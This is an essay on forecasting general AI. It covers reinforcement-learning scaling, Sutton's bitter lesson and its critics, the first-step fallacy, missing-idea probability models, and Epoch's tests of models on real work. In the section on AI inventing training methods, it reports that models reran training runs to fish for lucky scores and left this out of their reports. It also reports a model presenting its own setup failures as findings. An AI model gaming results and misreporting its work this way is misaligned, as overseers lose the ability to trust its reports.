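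The ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on the details of the training procedure. In one experiment, doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings, but many other popular refinements only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. With a stable procedure, Khatri and colleagues could use the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run to predict its performance up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

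This prediction covered only a doubling of compute, which is a short extrapolation. OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found much the same limit, with predictions for mathematics reliable up to about twice the compute and those for coding and planning less steady. It also found that a straight line, with the score rising by a fixed amount for each doubling of compute, fitted the observed range about as well as the S-curve. The ceiling usually shows only at budgets that most researchers can't reach, so a forecaster can't tell from an ordinary experiment whether progress is about to level off.

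Reinforcement learning also seems to need a lot of compute for each gain. In the charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times more compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more training compute.

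Developers could make such increases at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining (the initial training on text), multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI indicated in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. The coding agents of 2026 show that progress continued, so better training procedures, better practice tasks and longer answers must have offset some of the growth in compute required. The o1 charts also cover only one contest. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that further gains will take as little compute as those of the first reasoning models.

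### What has to be in place first

Making a network bigger is simple, and researchers could try it for decades. For most of that time it didn't help much, because added compute improves results only when several other conditions hold.

- The training objective has to keep rewarding better predictions and offer no easy way out. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can score perfectly with a few clues. A network that predicts text can always do a little better by learning more about what the text describes, until it reaches the floor.
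- The data have to contain patterns at every level of difficulty, from spelling to scientific argument, and have to resemble the work people want done.
- The architecture has to be able to represent those patterns, and signals have to pass through all its layers without dying away or blowing up.
- The optimiser, which is the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes in the weights, has to stay stable through a very long run. The simplest form of gradient descent usually does badly on large transformers.
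- The engineers need enough chips, software that keeps all of them working on one model, and settings that suit the model's size.

A mistake in any of these can stay hidden until the model is large. For example, a small programming error might let a trace of the next token leak into the input. A small network can't use the leak, so its results look normal, but a large one may learn to exploit it, which would make its training worthless.

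These conditions help to explain why a simple method took so long to succeed, and they affect what "only scale is missing" can mean. Engineers have met all five conditions for text, and all but the second are largely the same for other work. But for many jobs, nobody has the data. A company's records contain its decisions and profits but rarely show what would have happened if the managers had decided otherwise, and a bigger model can't extract a pattern that the records don't contain.

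### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research instead of from fitted curves. He drew on four fields:

- **Chess.** Most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search.
- **Go.** Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search. That effort became irrelevant about 20 years later, when programs combined large-scale search with learning from self-play.
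- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did far more computation. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Computer vision.** Researchers once looked for edges, cylinders and other features they had designed by hand. Deep networks dropped all of these, kept little more than convolution, and did much better.

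Sutton saw the same sequence each time. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

Sutton explained the success of general methods by the falling price of computation. Researchers work as if the compute available to them were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. If the price of compute halves every two years, a trick that makes a program three times as efficient saves as much as waiting a little over three years. The trick may also make the program more complicated and harder to scale.

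Khatri and colleagues found a small version of the same effect in their experiments. Some training procedures that did better than others at small compute budgets did worse at large ones.

The essay's second claim, which gets less attention, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Sutton argued that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods that can find this complexity. He was optimistic about simple methods but thought that what they have to learn has no simple description. This fits the contrast between short training programs and the enormous models they produce. It also weakens any inference from a short program to a short wait for general intelligence, since the learning may continue long after the program is written.

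### Brooks and Nielsen

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that people still supplied ingenuity, but in different places. They built assumptions about pictures into convolutional networks, chose the architecture for each problem, and collected and labelled the training images. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work.

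Brooks gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. Brooks thought that teaching a network this ability with enough labelled images was as much a way of putting in knowledge as building the ability in. He also objected to the computing resources required. Moore's law was slowing, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He argued that a solution should be judged by the total resources it uses, including human work.

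Some of this no longer holds. Vision Transformers work without most of the structure of convolutional networks, and language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. But it is still right to count all the human work, including that of the specialists who now write training material for AI companies.

Nielsen made a different complaint in his notes on the essay. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Deep Blue combined search with expert knowledge, and Nielsen guessed that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to it on the computers of 1997. Someone who wanted to win at chess that year would have been wrong to follow the bitter lesson.

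Nielsen also thought Sutton's examples were one-sided. Nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator. In factoring large numbers, better mathematical ideas have brought far more progress than faster chips. Some problems in particle physics were close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers built the known symmetries into the network. Nielsen rejected the objection that calculators aren't AI, because it defines AI as whatever human understanding has failed to solve, which makes the lesson true by definition. Language models have since complicated his point because they now write ordinary software. A general method then produces the specialised program, but that program still does the calculating.

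Sutton's four cases are also a small sample that he picked himself. In 2024, Mojtaba Yousefi and Jack Collins studied one of the four fields, computer vision, more systematically. They had language models rate the titles and abstracts of 20 years of papers from a leading conference, and found a marked shift towards general learning methods and heavier use of computation. This confirms that researchers in the field changed their approach, but it is weaker evidence that the new approach was better, since researchers also follow fashion and funding.

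### Are language models an example?

Many people have used the bitter lesson to justify spending more on language models, but Sutton doesn't think it clearly supports them. When Patel asked him about this in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that language models exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that the amount of text on the internet limits them. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

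His more basic objection is that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen next in the world. It has no goal, he argues, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong, and it doesn't adjust when events surprise it, whereas an animal tries things, sees the results and learns all its life.

Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so training had apparently given them the goal of solving problems. He suggested that models could start from text and learn the rest from experience. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He accepted that people could in principle start with human knowledge and add a scalable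 method later, but said this had always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into the approach they started with.

Events since then favour Patel on the narrower question. Developers have trained language models much further by having them practise on automatically scored tasks, which has brought large gains in programming and mathematics without a new starting point. Sutton's complaint about learning on the job still holds, because a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works.

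The disagreement also shows that the lesson is incomplete. A forecaster can't apply it until somebody decides which method counts as general and which as dependent on human knowledge. Language models are more general than expert systems, but they contain far more human knowledge than AlphaZero.

### A ranking without a distance

The winning methods in Sutton's examples were later replaced or extended. Hidden Markov models, a general and computation-heavy method, beat hand-built speech systems. Around 2012, deep networks replaced the other main part of speech recognisers, and some years later they began to replace the hidden Markov models too. Search beat approaches built on human knowledge at chess in 1997, but success at Go also required a way to learn an evaluation function. In both cases the bitter lesson correctly predicted which kind of method would win, but the winning method lacked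 an important idea that came later.

An invented example shows why we can't get a date from the bitter lesson. Suppose a program built on human knowledge scores 60 on a broad test of ability and gains 2 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while a general method scores 40 and gains 6. After five tenfold increases, both score 70, and with more compute the general method scores higher.

If AGI requires a score of 70, it arrives when the general method catches up. If it requires 100, the general method needs another five tenfold increases in compute, or 100,000 times more. If the method levels off at 90, it never reaches 100. The bitter lesson holds in all three cases. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know the score AGI requires and the shape of the curve beyond the last measurement, and Sutton's history includes neither.

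## How far a general method leaves us from general intelligence

A forecast that extrapolates a general method's rising score assumes that raising the score leads to AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus questioned this assumption in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Two editors of an AI anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus answered that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards a flight to the moon.

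Someone climbing a tree gets closer to the moon, but trees are only so tall, and nothing he learns about branches will help him build a rocket. Similarly, a general method can keep improving for years, and reaching general intelligence may still require something unrelated to it.

Dreyfus had a good deal of evidence from game playing, problem solving and translation, where he found early success and a burst of optimism followed by very little progress. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. GPS solved its puzzles but then stalled. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but programs still couldn't reliably choose the right word from the context.

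The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained why translation researchers had thought they were nearly finished. They had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. This objection is more useful than the tree analogy because it applies even if the method isn't a dead end. As long as people solve the easy problems first, which they nearly always do, a count of solved problems makes the remaining distance look shorter than it is.

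Dreyfus also had a theory of what was missing. He argued that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then counts out moves one by one. Programs could count out moves, but he thought no digital computer could be programmed to zero in, and that progress on tasks that need it would have to wait for a different kind of machine. Progress on translation, image recognition and Go came from trained networks rather than more search or more rules, so he was right about the methods of the time. AlphaGo's network even picks out promising moves before the search begins, which is close to zeroing in. But these networks run on digital computers, so he was wrong that a different kind of machine was needed. Papert (1968) made fun of Dreyfus's wider case in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and his favourite of Dreyfus's arguments was that a computer-controlled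 arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

### Mitchell's restatement and a reply

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updates the objection with newer examples. She notes that people hailed Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 in turn as steps towards general AI. Following Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel, she calls this the first-step fallacy.

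Mitchell adds that people keep making this mistake partly because they judge how hard a task is by how hard they find it themselves. Chess and integration feel difficult. Recognising a face or crossing a crowded pavement takes no conscious effort, but it relies on abilities that took far longer to evolve. A machine that succeeds at something people find hard therefore seems closer to general intelligence than it is. Mitchell expected the real obstacle to be common sense, and gave charades as an example of a game far beyond the AI of 2021.

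But her point about difficulty works in both directions. If chess was easier for machines than it looked, mathematics might be too, and AI systems have since proved major open conjectures. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the fallacy is real but disputes two of the examples. It argues that once researchers had solved chess-like games, they could apply the techniques to other problems that suit tree search. The reviewer also guessed that GPT-3 already had about 1% of general intelligence, against 0.001% for a chess program. Those percentages are made up, but GPT-3 was far broader than Deep Blue.

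The best reply to Dreyfus is that AGI is defined by the range of work it covers, so a system that can do half of that work has half of what the definition requires. By contrast, the moon is a single destination, and a man halfway up a tree has done none of the work of getting there. "Progress towards AGI" therefore means something for a broad trained model that it didn't mean for Deep Blue. Bar-Hillel's objection still applies to the other half of the work, which may take far more effort than the first or require an idea nobody has had.

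### Which ideas might be missing

Several well-known researchers are betting that current methods lack an idea needed for general intelligence, and they have raised a lot of money to look for it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes their plans.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling language models. He wants a model that predicts what will happen in abstract terms and leaves out irrelevant detail, whereas a language model predicts the exact next token. A system could then predict the results of possible actions before taking any. A robot running one such model from Meta moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

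Ilya Sutskever thinks current models generalise much worse than people do, and that fixing this will take research as well as bigger computers. For example, a teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is nearly seven million hours, or over 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo drove many of those miles to carry passengers and the teenager had already spent some 16 years learning how objects and people move, but no plausible correction for these differences would remove a factor that large.

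David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, agrees with Sutton that language models lean too heavily on human text. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company whose systems are supposed to learn everything from their own experience. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, thinks that a language model can only recombine what it has stored and needs a symbolic component to form new concepts. As evidence, his company says its system suggested a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar answer.

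These people agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is. If Silver is right that learning from experience is enough, Cao's symbols are unnecessary. A forecaster therefore can't count the missing ideas by adding up the proposals, and the right answer may not be among them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Otherwise, he thinks existing techniques might reach it with some further innovation.

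### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* has the most developed argument about one gap, learning on the job. It cites the money AI companies spend on environments where models practice specific tasks, such as building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they may one day use. Patel concludes that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, and AGI isn't close.

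One of Patel's examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a network for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth employing. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, the next small task will be different again, and nobody is going to build a training pipeline for each of the hundred judgements in a working day.

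The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. A company might teach a model common skills in advance simply because teaching them once is cheaper than teaching them again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but points out that most jobs also require knowledge of one particular company. A commenter on his essay suggested two other ways around the dilemma. A model with a long enough context and good notes might learn a job without changing its weights. Or thousands of copies could collect experience and build the training environments themselves. The copies would need perhaps a thousand times as much data as a person, but could still learn a new job sooner. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't work for everything, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

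GPT-6 Astra made progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games while writing down rules as it discovered them, which is some evidence that a model can learn by taking notes. However, those games are much shorter than a job, which can last for years.

Patel expected companies to have something they would call continual learning within a year, and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten. He also admitted that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers have solved several problems that once looked like the last ones, including general understanding and learning from a few examples, and each time jobs turned out to require more than anyone had listed. He expects this to happen again around 2030. This pattern is the best reason to distrust any short list of missing ideas, including Karnofsky's one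 to three breakthroughs and Patel's own emphasis on continual learning.

### How soon could a new idea come?

The writer Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if the sceptics are right that language models can't become AGI, AGI could still be a few years away, because the missing idea might arrive soon.

He estimates the wait from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In one common form, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

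s / (t + s).

Transformers appeared nine years ago, so t = 9. The chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years, since 3/(9 + 3) = 1/4, and 50% within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes t = 16 and gives an advance of that size a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years. People who expect language models to become AGI by themselves often predict it about that soon, so needing a new paradigm wouldn't necessarily mean a long delay.

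The rule uses only elapsed time, so its answer depends on which kind of advance one is forecasting. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning. Someone who applied the rule in 1977 would have given even odds of another landmark by 1987. That was almost exactly right if backpropagation counts as a landmark, and 23 years too early otherwise. The field of AI is 70 years old, so the rule gives AGI itself a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of arriving in the next ten years. For an advance as big as the transformer, it gives 10/19, or 53%.

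Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than Lindy's law implies, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI has begun to help them. He also expects less delay between the invention and its full use. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the computers for a successor already exist. If language models stop improving, companies can try the alternatives they already have and continue from the same point.

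This argument is convincing about computers but less so about data. The head of Odyssey, a world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They learn best from first-person video of ordinary chores, which is much scarcer than text, and some startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do the laundry. A new method could need years of data collection before it could use the chips already available.

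### One missing idea or three

Alexander's estimate is for a single idea. Suppose instead that major ideas arrive at random, once in nine years on average, and that AGI needs k of them. The chance of getting at least k within T years is

1 − e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!), with m = T/9.

For one idea and ten years, m is 1.11 and the chance is 1 − e^(−1.11), or 67%.

| Ideas still missing | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
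|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 4% | 31% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10% | 38% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 7% |

Karnofsky's range of one to three breakthroughs therefore makes general intelligence within ten years anything from likely to unlikely. Two forecasters who agree on how general deep learning is and how quickly the field produces new ideas can still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than six.

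Success on many different tasks isn't enough to determine which row to use. A method that needs one more idea and a method that needs three can have the same record so far, because both succeed on the tasks that don't require the missing ideas. The record does rule out some long lists of missing ideas. Anyone who said in 2016 that mathematics, conversation and programming each needed a separate breakthrough would have had to cross several items off. But a list gets shorter only if it includes the right items, and Patel's experience suggests that people leave many out.

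The other weak input is the rate of discovery. If AI doubled it, ten years would yield as many major ideas as twenty do now, and the chance of finding three missing ideas in ten years would rise from 10% to 38%. If only half of all major ideas are relevant to AGI, the chance of finding one missing idea in ten years falls from 67% to 43%. The model also assumes that every idea is equally hard to find, which Bar-Hillel would have doubted.

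### Real work in late 2026

One way to learn what models still can't do is to give them a real job, as Epoch AI did with its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the test, which gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that graders marked the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

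That doesn't mean the models had covered 65% of the distance, because they tended to meet the easier requirements, as Bar-Hillel would have predicted. They could suggest promising directions for research, but were worse at turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given plenty of examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

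Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if an employee had made them, so somebody still has to check and repair the work. A model's usefulness depends heavily on eliminating the last few errors. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one with an independent probability of 90%, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. At 99%, it meets them all 90% of the time. A model can therefore seem close to doing a task well for a long time and then become usable fairly suddenly. This has already happened with a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

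In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This gap of about 17 points in real work is a reason not to infer the distance to AGI from benchmarks.

Epoch is a small research organisation, and 11 tasks do not represent the whole economy. Its work is largely judgement and writing for a particular audience, which may be harder or easier for models than the average office job. The direction of the result is believable because it agrees with what people who like the models report. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and acknowledges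 that this leaves out dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Even by that definition, he finds areas where the model is well behind people.

### Can AI find the missing ideas?

The number of missing ideas would matter much less if AI could find them. Epoch tested this too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. For comparison, Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

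Neither model's method came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it slowed training so much that it achieved only 15% when the methods were compared over equal time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models barely mentioned this in their reports, or left it out.

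Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better than older ones but did not match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among them by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing the idea was evidently not enough, so the ability to carry out an idea is also part of what these models still need for general intelligence.

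Owen and Bye compared the models with a hard standard, a published success that most human researchers trying to invent a training method with the same budget would also fail to match. The test also covers only one invention. But the models' false reporting counts against them whatever the comparison, because a person has to check everything they produce.

Results are different when people choose the problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) looked at research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours. The company's agents completed an estimated 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This is fast progress, but somebody had already planned the research, so the figures are little evidence of whether people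 or agents will come up with the next idea like the transformer.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of the overall speed of progress at Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems with access to the company's internal data. METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects AGI soon and fears it, adds that on a naive extrapolation, fully automated AI research is less than a year away.

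METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, on which AI has improved most, and outsiders can't check it fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result is still the strongest recent support for inferring that a general method puts us close to general intelligence. It suggests that the method has started to speed up its own improvement, which neither GPS nor expert systems did.

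The results from Epoch, OpenAI and METR fit together if AI mainly speeds up the coding and experiments in research. *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November, describes a similar division of labour, in which AI systems run experiments and sometimes propose and test their own ideas, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Most ideas fail, so faster experiments help researchers find good ones sooner by letting them discard bad ones earlier. But if experiments take half the time needed to find a good idea and judgement takes the other half, making experiments instantaneous would only double the rate of finding good ideas.

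### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have drawn the nearness step's conclusion many times before. Dreyfus and Mitchell quote most of these examples.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion and has proved an important new theorem | 1967 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Claude Shannon | 1961 | Something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971–1976 |
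| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved | Within a generation |
| Shane Legg | 2008 | AI passes human level | Mid-2020s |

Simon's chess forecast came true in 1997, 30 years late. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, a well-known question in algebra, in 1996. Simon also predicted that a computer would write music of real aesthetic value and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs, but those predictions are harder to grade.

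In 1958, after some work on logic and chess, Simon and his colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to the problem-solving power the forecasts needed. This is the nearness step almost word for word, and they based it on a few simple techniques that had worked on more than one kind of problem.

*What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, found that optimism about AGI peaked between 1956 and about 1973, though even then the field was less unanimous than the famous quotations suggest. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems. This history doesn't support the common claim that AI researchers always think AGI is 20 years away. It contains one clear wave of failed forecasts about general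 intelligence, which is a small sample, and the forecasters in it had read one another's work.

Sceptics can misjudge progress too. In 1965, Dreyfus thought machines that could reliably read printed books were beyond the horizon. In 2018, Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I*, suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. He compared it with gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015. It is too early to judge his forecast, but eight years later models do much of the work it seemed to put centuries away. Brooks also recounts that researchers gave up on neural networks three times before the networks succeeded, so neither a boom nor a slump has been a reliable guide to how far a method can go.

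Legg's forecast is the most instructive on the list. It looks likely to fail if taken literally, since the best models of late 2026 still can't do Epoch's work to an employee's standard. But Legg made it 18 years ahead, and it came close by Mollick's narrower definition. In surveys from 2016 and 2018 that Mitchell cites, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. Legg's forecast may well prove more accurate than theirs.

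Estimates of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll from April and May 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with outstanding track records. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two, and Mowshowitz fears it will come much sooner.

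Part of the spread comes from definitions, because beating the top tenth of every profession is a harder test than matching ordinary workers in most professions. The rest reflects different guesses about what is missing. In the random-arrival model, the median wait from 2026 is 24 years for three ideas, which gives 2050, and about six years for one, which gives 2032. The expert panel's date fits the model if about three ideas as important as the transformer are still missing, though the experts may have reached that date in some other way.
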